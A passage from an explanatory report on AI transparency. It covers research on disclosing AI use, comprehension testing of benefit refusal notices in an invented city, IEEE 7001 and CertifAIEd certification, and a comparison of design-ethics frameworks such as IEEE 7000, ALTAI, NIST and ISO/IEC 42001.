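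These participants seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and the absence of a label as a sign of truth. If the city's refusal letters said only that an AI system had advised the officer, some claimants might likewise distrust a correct refusal. Claimants whose letters lacked that line might assume that an officer had read their claim with care. Stating the reason for the refusal gives both groups something they can check.

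### Losing trust by being honest

Disclosure can also change what people think of whoever makes it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI in their work. The effect held for supervisors, subordinates and professors, and for tasks from analysis to art. The research consisted of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

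People who hide their use of AI and are later found out lose even more trust than those who admit it, the researchers explain in an article for the University of Arizona.

A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), traced the effect to a feeling that people who use AI are departing from normal practice, less committed to their work and less authentic. A further experiment found the same pattern, which is reassuring, though the same two researchers ran it.

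The best counter-evidence comes from a study of 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had the engineers review the same four pieces of code, and randomly varied each author's apparent seniority and apparent use of AI. Reviewers rated supposedly junior authors as less competent, but the use of AI made no detectable difference. The paper also cites research by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where only reviewers who had not taken up AI marked their colleagues down for using it.

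The penalty may therefore fade as AI becomes ordinary. However, Butler and colleagues did not check whether each reviewer had noticed the disclosure, which was part of a short message beside the code, and anyone who missed it could not have trusted the author less because of it. At least some reviewers did notice, since they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code and in 7 of 236 on the rest. Benefits claimants are also much more like the general public than like Microsoft engineers.

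Lower trust looks like a failure of disclosure in these experiments, rather than its purpose, because people marked down the person who disclosed even when the quality of the work was the same. That gives everyone a reason not to disclose. The city can reduce the problem by putting the disclosure in its letter template, so that no officer has to decide whether to include it.

The refusal letter is a different case. A claimant who believes an officer studied her claim carefully is wrong, since the officer had six minutes and a recommendation to refuse. If learning this makes her trust the letter less, her trust is closer to what the letter deserves. Research on news suggests a similar benefit. LeeYouk reports that readers who saw detailed disclosures about AI use and human oversight trusted the news less and were less inclined to subscribe, but also checked sources more. A publisher would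 regret the lost subscriptions, but an honest disclosure ought to encourage readers to check sources.

Whether people become suspicious of the right decisions matters more than their level of trust, which can't show on its own whether disclosure helps. The city can check this by looking at what people do.

### Whether people can act on what they learn

None of these experiments followed people who were trying to overturn a decision about themselves. Kim and colleagues asked participants how well they thought they could act on an answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked what participants intended to do, so the city will have to measure for itself what people actually do.

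A tester could start by giving volunteers a made-up refusal based on a misread back payment, together with the usual notice, and asking them to get the decision changed. A volunteer succeeds by finding the right form or telephone number, identifying the misread back payment and meeting the deadline. Watching ten people try would probably expose the worst obstacles, such as a helpline that nobody answers.

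In live use, the city can compare claimants whom it refused wrongly with those whom it refused rightly. Senior officers would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals to know which are which. The following percentages are invented:

| Letter | Wrongly refused claimants who contest | Rightly refused claimants who contest |
|---|---|---|
| Old letter | 20% | 10% |
| Notice A | 50% | 12% |
| Notice B | 50% | 48% |

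Notice A helps people recognise a mistake. Notice B leads just as many wrongly refused claimants to appeal, but seems to do so by making everybody suspicious, and the extra appeals would delay the cases that deserve to succeed. Both notices might get the same low score in a survey of trust.

### A worked comprehension test

In this invented example, the city requires that at least 80% of claimants with flagged claims can state the main reason for the flag after reading the notice. The city chose that figure and has to justify it. Suppose the team picks 40 of these claimants at random and asks each to read the notice and explain the flag in their own words. Two testers mark the answers separately against the case records and agree that 31 of the 40 (77.5%) are correct.

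The estimate misses the threshold, but another 40 claimants might have done better or worse. A confidence interval shows how much room there is for chance. The Wilson interval suits small samples and percentages near 100:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (0.775), n is the number of people (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula becomes (0.823 ± 0.138) ÷ 1.096, which gives an interval of about 63% to 88%.

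The true share could therefore be well below 80% or comfortably above it, so the team can't conclude that the notice has met the requirement or that it has failed. With only 40 people, the whole interval would lie above 80% only if at least 37 answered correctly, and below 80% only if 27 or fewer did, so any result from 28 to 36 would be inconclusive.

The team should write down a rule for such cases before it tests anyone. Mitrevska and colleagues had a similar problem when they chose their AI-generated faces. They counted a face as reliably artificial-looking only if the lower end of its 95% interval was above their threshold. The city should do the same, because passing a bad notice would harm the claimants. Until the notice passes, the city should list the requirement in the value register as "not shown to be met".

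Next, the team should read the nine wrong answers before paying for a bigger test. Suppose 10 of the 40 claimants read the local language poorly, and only 4 of them gave the right reason, compared with 27 of the other 30. The interval for those ten runs from about 17% to 69%. Ten people is a very small sample, but even the top of that range is below 80%, so the team has good reason to write the notice in simpler words and offer translations.

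The team should then test the new version on different people, since the first 40 have already had practice. To estimate a share near 80% to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 246 people (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²). If it rounds this up to 250, at least 213 people (85.2%) have to answer correctly for the notice to pass.

Under this standard, a notice that exactly 85% of all claimants understood would pass only about half the time, while one that 90% understood would almost always pass, so the team should aim for 90%. It also has to fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding claimants and recalculating until the interval lies above 80%, it will eventually pass a poor notice by luck. The sample should include enough people who read the language poorly to check whether that group meets its separate minimum.

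At 2,000 flagged claims a year, the test would take about three months if half the people invited take part. The team should record who did not respond, since people who never open the city's letters are unlikely to answer its invitations. An advice charity may be able to reach some of them. Meanwhile, claimants will keep receiving notices that many of them may not understand. If a quarter of those with flagged claims read the language poorly, as in the sample, an officer could phone everyone in that group, with an interpreter if necessary, by making about ten calls a week.

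## Assessing and certifying a system's transparency

The invented city's only information about its assistant's transparency comes from its own team. A council auditor, or another city considering buying the assistant, needs a way to check that information. IEEE 7001 provides one method, and IEEE's CertifAIEd programme provides another that ends with a certificate.

### RoboTED, a robot toy

A system transparency assessment records which IEEE 7001 level an existing system reaches for each of the five groups, with the evidence for each. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate one on RoboTED, the fictional toy bear that Winfield and Winkle had already put through an ethical risk assessment. The bear has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, talks through a chatbot that runs on remote computers, and can shuffle and crawl.

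That risk assessment had found many hazards. A child could trip over the toy or become addicted to it, and someone could hack it. The toy also kept no record of events, so investigators could hardly have worked out what happened in an accident. The risk assessment recommended adding an event data recorder, and the transparency assessment assumes the maker has added one.

| Group | Levels | Evidence |
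|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A manual for parents on using the toy, its risks, keeping hackers out and checking that personal data is gone; an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| Public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it |
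| Accident investigators | 2 | The data recorder |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment, which they can see |

The level for investigators depends on the assumption that the toy has a recorder. Without one, the level would be 0. An assessor of a real toy should therefore record 0 until the toys that customers buy include the recorder, and keep the planned level in the specification.

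Two other entries are open to challenge. Under the draft's rule for the public, a machine should identify itself at the start of any interaction, but RoboTED does so only when it starts up or wakes. A friend who comes to play an hour later could mistake it for an ordinary teddy bear and not realise that its eyes are cameras.

The entry for lawyers may also be too high. In the same paper's example of a hospital cleaning robot, level 1 for lawyers is certified quality management and level 2 is an ethical risk assessment. On most of the scales, each level includes the ones below it. If that holds for lawyers, RoboTED's maker needs both, but the outline mentions only the risk assessment.

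These are minor objections to a short illustration, but they show why it is useful to put the evidence next to each level. A sceptic can dispute one entry without repeating the whole assessment.

### The CertifAIEd criteria for transparency

CertifAIEd has separate criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A group of volunteers wrote the transparency criteria, which are not a consensus standard, meaning one that interested parties have agreed on through a formal procedure. IEEE prints "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" near the front of the document.

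The criteria start from nine factors. Six are "drivers", which support transparency:

- The organisation has the governance, skills and will to be transparent.
- It describes clearly what the system does and where people will use it.
- Users know when they are interacting with an AI system.
- People can have confidence in how the system behaves.
- Users can control the system and give feedback.
- The organisation keeps up its ethical commitments throughout the system's life.

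The other three are the inhibitors that came up when the city decided what to withhold: concealment or deception, fear of liability, and trade secrets. IEEE included them because such pressures can stop a well-meaning organisation from being transparent.

Each factor has one or more requirements, 28 in all. IEEE marks 26 as mandatory and recommends the other two, which concern simulating or modelling how the system will operate.

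IEEE also names the duty holders for each requirement, but the published table assigns all 28 requirements to all five groups: developers, integrators (who combine components into a working system), operators, maintainers and regulators. So the invented city and its supplier would still have to settle in their contract who does what.

Low-impact systems must meet the fewest requirements and medium-impact systems must meet more. High-impact systems, which could harm people's health, safety or welfare, must meet all of them. The city's assistant would surely count as high-impact.

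However, the city could not read all the criteria it would have to meet. The full criteria have three levels of detail, which are separate from the three levels of impact, and IEEE's document contains only the first. Every requirement in it has the low-impact mark. A claimants' charity checking the city's certificate against the criteria would have the same problem.

Assessors judge the evidence in two ways. They look for critical failings in the mandatory requirements, and they give an overall score:

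| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Excels baseline requirements |
| 4 | Sustains baseline requirements |
| 3 | Meets baseline requirements (the usual pass mark) |
| 2 | Needs improvement |
| 1 | Does not meet requirements |

A particularly risky element may need a score above 3. IEEE does not explain how "sustaining" a requirement differs from meeting it, or how to combine scores for separate requirements. A simple average of 5, 3 and 1, for example, would be 3. An assessor searching for critical failings should notice the 1, but only if they consider it critical.

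The drafting is rough in places, perhaps because there was no formal vote. For example, one mandatory requirement reads "Presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", although the evidence for meeting it is an absence of court cases.

### Showing that users know they are dealing with AI

The driver on awareness concerns systems that "a reasonable person might confuse for a human being". Its three requirements are mandatory even for a low-impact system. Users must know what type of system they are dealing with, including whether it contains AI, be able to opt out, and be able to challenge a decision "effectively and efficiently".

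As evidence, the organisation has to produce:

- the information it gives users, which should be reasonable and proportionate;
- the way it delivers this before use, such as a product specification, terms and conditions or a pop-up box;
- a way for users to acknowledge the information or consent;
- a way to opt out, such as speaking to a human operator;
- a way to challenge the system's decision.

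These requirements go further than a notice that a chatbot is a machine, but the evidence is not strong enough to show that a system meets them. Terms and conditions can count as evidence that users are aware, though few people read them. A complaint form shows that users can send a challenge, but not that anyone deals with it. To judge whether challenges are effective and efficient, an assessor would need figures such as how long the organisation takes to answer and how many wrong decisions it reverses.

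In the invented city, the end users are the officers, who are unlikely to mistake the assistant for a colleague. An assessor who read the criteria literally could pass the city on this driver without asking about claimants.

If the assessor treated claimants as users, the opt-out would require the city to let a claimant ask for an officer to decide without the assistant. That might even be safer for her, since in the city's invented figures, officers' refusals were wrong slightly less often before they had the assistant.

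### Who holds a certificate

In *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021), IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA, presented Vienna as the first city in the world to earn the mark. The certificate covers only one piece of software at Wiener Stadtwerke, a city-owned utility group. The group's energy company gets more than 1,000 customer e-mails a day. The software sorts them into about 15 categories, and then a person reads and answers each one.

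Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, describes the assessment in IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*. Five IEEE experts rated how likely the software was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They judged the overall risk to be low and accountability to be the most relevant set of criteria. The company then gathered evidence for 43 accountability criteria in a 150-page document. The evidence included screenshots, minutes of meetings, organisation charts and results of data analysis (Wiener Stadtwerke, 2022). The experts sent back comments on each criterion and confirmed that the software deserved the certificate.

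So the best-known CertifAIEd certificate did not involve the transparency criteria. Wiener Stadtwerke nevertheless tells the public that its program is certified under a scheme meant to ensure "transparency, privacy and more". This describes the scheme fairly, but a customer would probably conclude that IEEE had checked the software's transparency.

The second example is Digicust, an Austrian start-up that automates customs clearance. According to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024), the testing company TÜV SÜD assessed Digicust's software over about a year, using criteria that included transparency, and then issued its first CertifAIEd certificate. The announcement traces the criteria to IEEE 7000, but the bibliography of the transparency criteria does not list that standard, so the certificate is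 not proof that a team followed it.

IEEE SA's certificate, *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification*, identifies the product as "DEXTER IDP", version 06.2024. It gives no scores and refers readers to an assessment report "issued to the submitter" (Digicust). IEEE disclaims any warranty or liability.

In both cases, the public learns that the product passed but not how well it did on each criterion. In a comment under Schabus's article, a reader considering the scheme asked to see the Vienna report, or at least the lists of values and criteria. Information about who may carry out an assessment is much easier to find. IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* names about 300 authorised assessors, up from the 167 that Business Wire reported in November 2024.

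IEEE also licenses a lesser label, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* describes the required assessment as a basic review that does not meet the requirements for certification. A company pays $499 a year to list its product and can upgrade to full certification for $2,999. A hurried buyer could easily confuse the two labels.

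### What a pass proves

An assessor can establish three quite different things, and a certificate rarely makes clear which of them it rests on.

| The assessor establishes that | For example | It may still be true that |
|---|---|---|
| a document exists | RoboTED has a manual | nobody reads it, or it is wrong |
| the system has a property | RoboTED announces that it is a robot | the people who need the information don't get it |
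| an organisation followed a process | RoboTED's maker carried out a risk assessment | the process missed something important |

RoboTED's assessment and the CertifAIEd criteria both contain all three, though the evidence CertifAIEd requires is mostly documents. Schabus describes the Vienna panel judging material the company had put together, and mentions no test in which the experts ran e-mails through the software. Reviewers who see only what a company submits will struggle to notice what it left out.

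Some certificates cover only an organisation's processes. Suprema, a maker of biometric access systems, was certified in 2026 against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) explains that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI rather than how well a product performs. An employee wrongly locked out by one of these systems cannot tell from the certificate whether anyone will be able to explain why.

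Properties are the easiest to check independently, because an assessor can just use the system. Winfield and colleagues mention checking that a medical system encrypts patients' data and shows it only to listed providers. Users can sometimes run such checks themselves; for example, a parent can switch the toy on and listen.

To assess the city's assistant, the assessor should pick flagged claims at random from the log instead of accepting examples chosen by the city. The assessor can then apply the city's repeated-run check to each notice. This check tests whether the stated reasons are the real ones, but not whether claimants understand them.

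### Marking one's own work, or paying someone else to

Self-assessment is cheap, and the people who built a system usually know where its problems are. They can also assess it early enough to fix them. But a team that thinks its notice is clear will tend to accept weak evidence for that, and a launch date gives any team a reason not to check thoroughly.

Hiring an outside assessor helps with the first problem more than the second, because the assessor wants to be hired again. In CertifAIEd, the assessor begins by discussing the client's goals, expected outcomes and budget, according to IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification*. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* calls the assessment a "collaboration" with the client's development team, while IEEE elsewhere calls it "independent". It could be both if one person advised the client and another decided the result, though a firm paid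 to do both jobs would be assessing its own advice.

When TÜV SÜD announced Digicust's certificate, the manager who had carried out the audit praised the company's goal of building a "demonstrably fairer and more trustworthy" product. None of this shows that any assessor was lenient. Companies normally pay their own auditors, but Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid, approved Enron's misleading accounts. If assessors published how many applicants fail, outsiders could better judge how strict they are.

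Accreditation, in which another body checks the certifier, is a partial remedy. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Australian company became one of four certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand. Accreditation should exclude incompetent certifiers, but the client still pays the certifier. As with the city's auditor, the council or an ombudsman should choose the assessor, and the fee should come from a separate budget.

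### "Complete confidence in total system behavior"

IEEE defines the driver on confidence as having "complete confidence in total system behavior", which an organisation may achieve through simulation and prediction. No complex AI system can currently offer this. A language model's output varies, and nobody can test every document a claimant might send.

Testing cannot rule out rare failures. If a tester finds no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the invented city tested 3,000 notices and found no false reasons, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or two of the 2,000 claimants whose claims the assistant flags each year. This estimate holds only if the test claims resemble real ones.

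Under this driver, IEEE also requires organisations to log deviations in the system's behaviour, design the system to correct them and tell users what to do when they occur. These duties would be pointless if everyone had complete confidence in the system, so the assessor presumably scores the duties and treats the definition as an ideal. That is a sensible way to run an assessment, but a company's sales staff will prefer to quote the ideal, so the certificate should make clear that the assessor scored the duties.

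Some of the evidence also doesn't suit many products. For example, IEEE asks for records of a "consensus algorithm", a procedure by which several computers agree on shared data, but a single AI assistant in a benefits office doesn't need one. IEEE lets assessors adapt the criteria to an industry, which would solve this problem. It would also let them drop requirements that are merely inconvenient, so they should list whatever they leave out.

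### The case for certification

Defenders of the schemes can fairly answer many of these criticisms. IEEE acknowledges that the process cannot cover every eventuality and that the criteria will go out of date without regular revision, and it does not present certification as a guarantee. Schabus found useful suggestions for improvement in the experts' comments and expected later assessments to be easier. He works for the certified company and was writing on IEEE's website, but his claim is modest and plausible. Few companies would assemble 150 pages of evidence about an e-mail sorter without the prospect of an outside review.

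Smaller companies may gain more from an assessment, since they rarely employ an AI ethics specialist. Companies are more likely to show an assessor their failures if they know the report will stay private.

The commercial case is weaker. IEEE SA's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* promises faster sales and lower insurance premiums, but gives no figures for either. If certificates do help companies sell, buyers have more need to know what the assessor checked.

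Business Wire describes a 2024 specification, led by an IEEE project manager, that grades a system on six principles, including transparency, instead of passing or failing it. A label with such grades could have shown Wiener Stadtwerke's customers whether anyone had graded the software's transparency, and the company could still have kept its minutes and screenshots private.

The need is likely to grow. IEEE is now promoting certification of AI products for children, in IEEE SA's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026), so the next talking bear that an assessor sees may be a real one. Parents, or a city buying software, could reasonably put these questions to the assessor:

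1. Which version did you assess, and is it the one people use now?
2. Which criteria did you apply, which did you leave out, and was transparency among them?
3. Did you test the system yourself, and who chose the test cases?
4. Did you speak to anyone the system affects who doesn't work for the maker or its customers?
5. Who chose you, who paid you, and did your firm help prepare the evidence?
6. What did the maker refuse to show you?
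7. Where did the system score lowest, and may I read that part of the report?
8. What change to the system would make you withdraw the certificate?

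## Choosing between design-ethics frameworks

A team can treat transparency as an ethical requirement without using the IEEE standards. Five other frameworks are prominent enough that a client, funder or regulator may well bring them up. They differ mainly in whether they prescribe transparency from the start or leave the team to discover that it matters, and in how much an outsider can check afterwards.

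### Five alternatives

Value sensitive design is the oldest of the five. Batya Friedman, an American information scientist, developed it with colleagues in the 1990s. A team moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In conceptual work, the team identifies whom a technology affects and which values are at stake. In empirical work, it finds out what those people think and do, and in technical work, it examines how the design helps or hinders the values. The framework has no fixed list of values, so the team considers transparency only if somebody raises it or the analysis identifies it. Transparency did come up in an early project on the Mozilla web browser, where Friedman and colleagues changed how people learned about cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. They divided informed consent into parts such as disclosure, comprehension and agreement,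 and designed a display that showed cookies as they arrived.

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which Spiekermann saw a team apply to a fighter jet, is a checklist that the EU's High-Level Expert Group published in July 2020. It turns the group's seven requirements, including transparency, into questions that a team answers about its own system. The transparency questions cover whether the team can trace which data and model led to a decision, whether it explains decisions to users, and whether it keeps surveying users to find out if they understand them. The survey question is a good one because a system can reach a high level in IEEE 7001 without anyone testing users' comprehension.

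Philip Brey, a philosopher, and Brandt Dainow developed Ethics by Design for AI in EU-funded research projects. In 2021 the European Commission published a version as guidance for applicants for research funding. The framework derives requirements from six values, including transparency, and assigns tasks to the phases of a project, from setting objectives to testing. A developer about to collect data can therefore look up what transparency requires at that point. The transparency requirements include telling people they are dealing with AI, explaining the system's purpose and limits, and keeping records of design decisions.

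The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and its risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results. NIST separates three ideas that IEEE 7001 puts under transparency. In NIST's terms, transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how the system reached its decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the person reading it. In the invented city, the claimant would learn that software flagged her claim (transparency), that it added up the deposits in her bank statement (explainability), and that it counted a one-off back payment as regular income (interpretability).

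ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations. It resembles the older standards for managing quality and information security, in which an organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An annex lists controls, several of which concern information for users, external reporting and telling people about incidents. An organisation can omit a control if it justifies doing so in writing.

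### The benefits assistant under each framework

The table applies all seven frameworks to the invented city's assistant.

| Framework | Is transparency given or discovered? | Whom does the city consult? | What must it write down? | What does it disclose, and to whom? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Discovered in interviews, then compared with law and guidelines | Officers, claimants, advisers and critics | A value register that links the claimant's notice to the concern behind it | How it handled ethical concerns, to stakeholders | Yes, whether it followed the process |
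| IEEE 7001 | Given, with a scale for each group | Nobody in particular, though choosing levels well takes interviews | The level for each group, with evidence | Whatever the level requires, such as answers to "why?" for officers | Yes, by testing the assistant |
| Value sensitive design | Discovered | Officers and claimants, as direct and indirect stakeholders | Nothing fixed | Whatever the team decides | Not against a set requirement |
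| ALTAI | Given | Mainly its own staff from several departments | Answers to the questions | Notice of AI and explanations, to users; the answers can stay private | Only if the city shares its answers |
| Ethics by Design for AI | Given | Mainly the project team, with stakeholders' help | How it met the requirements in each phase | Purpose, abilities and limits, to users | Ethics reviewers can, in EU-funded research |
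| NIST framework | Given, but the city decides how much is enough | Staff, outside experts and affected communities | Risks, measurements and decisions | Depends on the risks it finds | An auditor can read the records, but NIST issues no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Given, as part of several controls | The "interested parties" it identifies | A policy, risk and impact assessments, and reasons for omitting controls | Documentation to users, and news of incidents | Yes, a certifier can audit the management system |

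Talking to claimants is central only to IEEE 7000 and value sensitive design. The other frameworks encourage consultation to varying degrees, but the city could answer most of the ALTAI questions without speaking to any claimants.

None of the seven frameworks guarantees a letter that names the back payment. Under IEEE 7000, the letter depends on somebody raising the problem and the executives ranking it highly. Under IEEE 7001, it depends on the city treating claimants as users. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the city to work out what information interested parties need, but a hurried manager might decide that claimants need only a leaflet.

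### What the tests of IEEE 7000 measured

IEEE 7000 has the most impressive reported numbers. Spiekermann and Winkler report that stakeholders in three case studies each named 16 to 19 values on average. For the telemedicine start-up, the method identified 54 different harms and 63 benefits. They also state that it detects ten times more harms than ordinary development.

These figures come from research on students, which Bednar and Spiekermann published in full in 2023. The researchers were hardly neutral, since Spiekermann wrote the first draft of the standard and Bednar was her doctoral student.

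The "stakeholders" were 71 master's students of information systems in Vienna. Twelve worked on an app for bike couriers who deliver restaurant food, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, in 18 teams, on the telemedicine platform. After about six hours of lectures on innovation, they drew up a product roadmap (a plan of the features a company will add over time) by considering new technology, competitors and what users would presumably want. Some weeks later, after six hours on ethical theory, they planned the same product again using the questions about consequences, character and duty that IEEE 7000 later standardised.

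| Average per student, or per team for telemedicine | Product roadmap | Ethics task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of stakeholders mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Kinds of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The averages for the three products in the ethics task were 19.4, 16.1 and 18.9, which is evidently where "16 to 19 values" comes from. But the 18.9 is an average per team, and none of the people counted was a courier, a parent or a patient looking for a doctor.

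The claim of ten times more harms does not match the published data. Participants listed an average of ten harms in the ethics task and none in their roadmaps, so the ratio is undefined. More seriously, only the ethics task asked for harms. People asked to plan features will mostly list features, so a fairer comparison would have added a line to the roadmap instructions asking what could go wrong.

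Everyone also did the roadmap first, so by the ethics task they had already thought about the product once and attended more lectures. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that the fixed order calls for caution. To reduce its effect, they counted an idea in the ethics task only if the same participant had not mentioned it before, which makes the rise in the number of ideas more convincing.

The correction probably distorts the originality score, though, which they calculated as follows:

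originality = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) ÷ k

Here k is the number of a participant's ideas, and each s is the share of participants who had that idea. If someone has three ideas that 80%, 60% and 10% of participants had, the average is 50% and the score is 0.5. Common ideas such as IT security tended to come up in the roadmap. Removing them from the second task leaves the rarer ones, so the score would probably have risen even if the ethical theories had no effect.

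The question about consequences produced the most ideas (9.3 on average) and the question about duty the fewest (2.5), but the ideas about duty were more unusual. A team that asks only about consequences to save time would miss most of the effects on people's character, such as patients becoming impatient because they can always reach a doctor online.

The environment accounted for only about 1% of the students' value ideas in the ethics task and none in the roadmaps. Preserving the environment is one of the standard's own criteria for ranking values, so a simple checklist would have filled this gap.

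The research does not answer the main question for transparency, which is whether a framework leads to products that users understand better, because the students only planned products on paper. Designers may also notice a harm without acting on it. *Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023) reports that participants stayed optimistic about the technology and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down themselves. The later steps of IEEE 7000, from requirements to controls, are supposed to prevent this, but these experiments did not test them.

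### Accounts from organisations that used it

UNICEF used the method on Yoma, a platform for young people in Africa. In a debriefing interview, Yoma's chief technology officer estimated that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". Spiekermann and Winkler report that he would "definitely use it again", because he thought it served stakeholders instead of the usual "founder-mentality". A change that large might worry a manager with a fixed budget. The estimate is encouraging, but it comes from one person, who gave it to one of the method's developers, and there was no comparison project.

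The case most like the city's assistant comes from msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy. It is developing a business management system with an AI assistant for the country's largest private education provider, and used IEEE 7000 in a series of workshops for the project. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering, says the workshops exposed blind spots and built trust with the client's works council, which represents employees. The client valued having a place to air its worries. Schröder gives no figures and describes no requirement that changed as a result. It would be useful to know whether the young people the client coaches took part in the workshops as well as its employees.

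Another IEEE Europe interview covers datahub.tirol, a regional data space for businesses, researchers and public bodies, which used the standard from the start of its design. *How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025) also draws on interviews about writing the standard and adopting it early. Interviews like these help a team learn what the work involves, but they are less useful for judging whether it is worthwhile, because people whose projects went badly rarely volunteer for case studies.

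It is hard to tell how many organisations use IEEE 7000. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW and UNICEF tested it successfully, that the City of Vienna included it in its 2023 strategy, and that the university has trained more than 250 students since 2021. It adds that Austria's standards body certified 43 professionals in the first nine months of a training scheme. WU Vienna is Spiekermann's university, and most of the examples are Austrian. The training figures count people who learned the method, some of whom may never have used it on a product.

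The British foreword to the joint ISO/IEC/IEEE edition is less favourable. In it, the responsible UK committee wrote in 2023 that the standard "has not been widely used internationally" and urged caution in applying it. The committee also complained that it had no opportunity to comment on the text, which may have influenced its view. However, it had no product to sell, and its description of adoption seems consistent with the published cases.

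### Evidence on the alternatives

Value sensitive design has a much longer record. Spiekermann and Winkler credit it with more than 200 case studies, though they think it lacks a process that companies can follow consistently. Other critics, cited by Bednar and Spiekermann, object that it commits to no ethical theory, so a team may simply record people's preferences and call them ethics. Many teams seem to have adopted a theory without saying so. A review by Winkler and Spiekermann found that more than half of the projects it covered analysed harms and benefits, roughly as a utilitarian would.

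The complaint about process is a little unfair, because value sensitive design includes the value hierarchy, which *Designing for Values*, an online textbook, describes as a way to get from abstract values to concrete design requirements. A team puts a value at the top, general principles below it and exact requirements at the bottom. In the invented city, "transparency" might lead to "claimants can find out why" and then to "the notice names the main reason in its first paragraph". A value register has a similar chain but adds threats and controls.

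One of the more informative studies of ALTAI comes from the car industry. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Borg and colleagues (2021) applied the list to a system they were developing. They found most of it applicable, but concluded they could disregard some of the questions on human agency and transparency. They also found that a supplier could not address the questions about society and the environment on its own, and recommended different versions of the list for different industries and stages of development.

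A driver has no time to read an explanation while the car is braking, but a crash investigator will want one afterwards. Skipping some transparency questions is understandable given the driver's situation, but IEEE 7001 is a better approach because its separate scales let a team set a low level of transparency for drivers and a high one for investigators.

ISO/IEC 42001 has spread quickly among large companies. Amazon's cloud business was certified in 2024 and Anthropic in early 2025. Their certificates, like Suprema's, cover management rather than products. NIST does not certify anyone, so there is no comparable count of companies using its framework. Independent researchers have rarely followed either framework through a whole project and then asked users what they understood.

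Some of the most practical research does not depend on any of the seven frameworks. In *Transparency and explainability of AI systems*, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) examined the ethical guidelines of 16 organisations, almost all of which stressed transparency, and then worked with practitioners on turning the guidelines into requirements. The researchers proposed specifying who needs an explanation, what it should cover, in which situation, and who or what provides it. For the city, one requirement might be "When the assistant flags a claim, the notice explains the main reason to the claimant." A team could write that in an afternoon, but it would still have to find out whether a notice is the right way to reach the claimant.

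Nobody appears to have published a head-to-head trial of these frameworks. A useful trial would give similar teams the same brief and number of hours, randomly assign each a framework, and build what they designed. Testers who did not know which framework each team had used would then check how many people affected by a decision could state the reason for it. Until someone runs such a trial, a choice between frameworks has to rest mostly on argument.

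### Starting from interviews or from a list

One argument for open interviews is that they uncover more values than a standard list. The telemedicine case produced 13 groups of core values, according to Spiekermann, compared with the five that appear most often in published guidelines. Students working on the teddy bear thought of human contact, which a developer using a standard list of AI principles would probably have missed. Spiekermann also observes that companies tend to take up ethics only when a law, an audit or a scandal forces them to. Such a company can complete a list late and change nothing, but it would find an interview with an angry claimant in the first month harder to ignore.

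Those who prefer lists can point to the students' neglect of the environment. Lists can also help junior staff. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* describes how Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and give more influence to individuals who were already raising concerns. A developer in the invented city who thinks the notice is misleading has a better chance of delaying the launch if she can point to an unanswered question on an official form.

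However, reading a list may have no effect. In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas. Some were first shown the ACM code and told to take it into account, but their decisions did not differ detectably from the others'. A code of ethics is much more general than ALTAI, which at least requires answers, but the result suggests that a list needs to be tied to a decision. For example, the city could refuse to launch until somebody has signed each answer.

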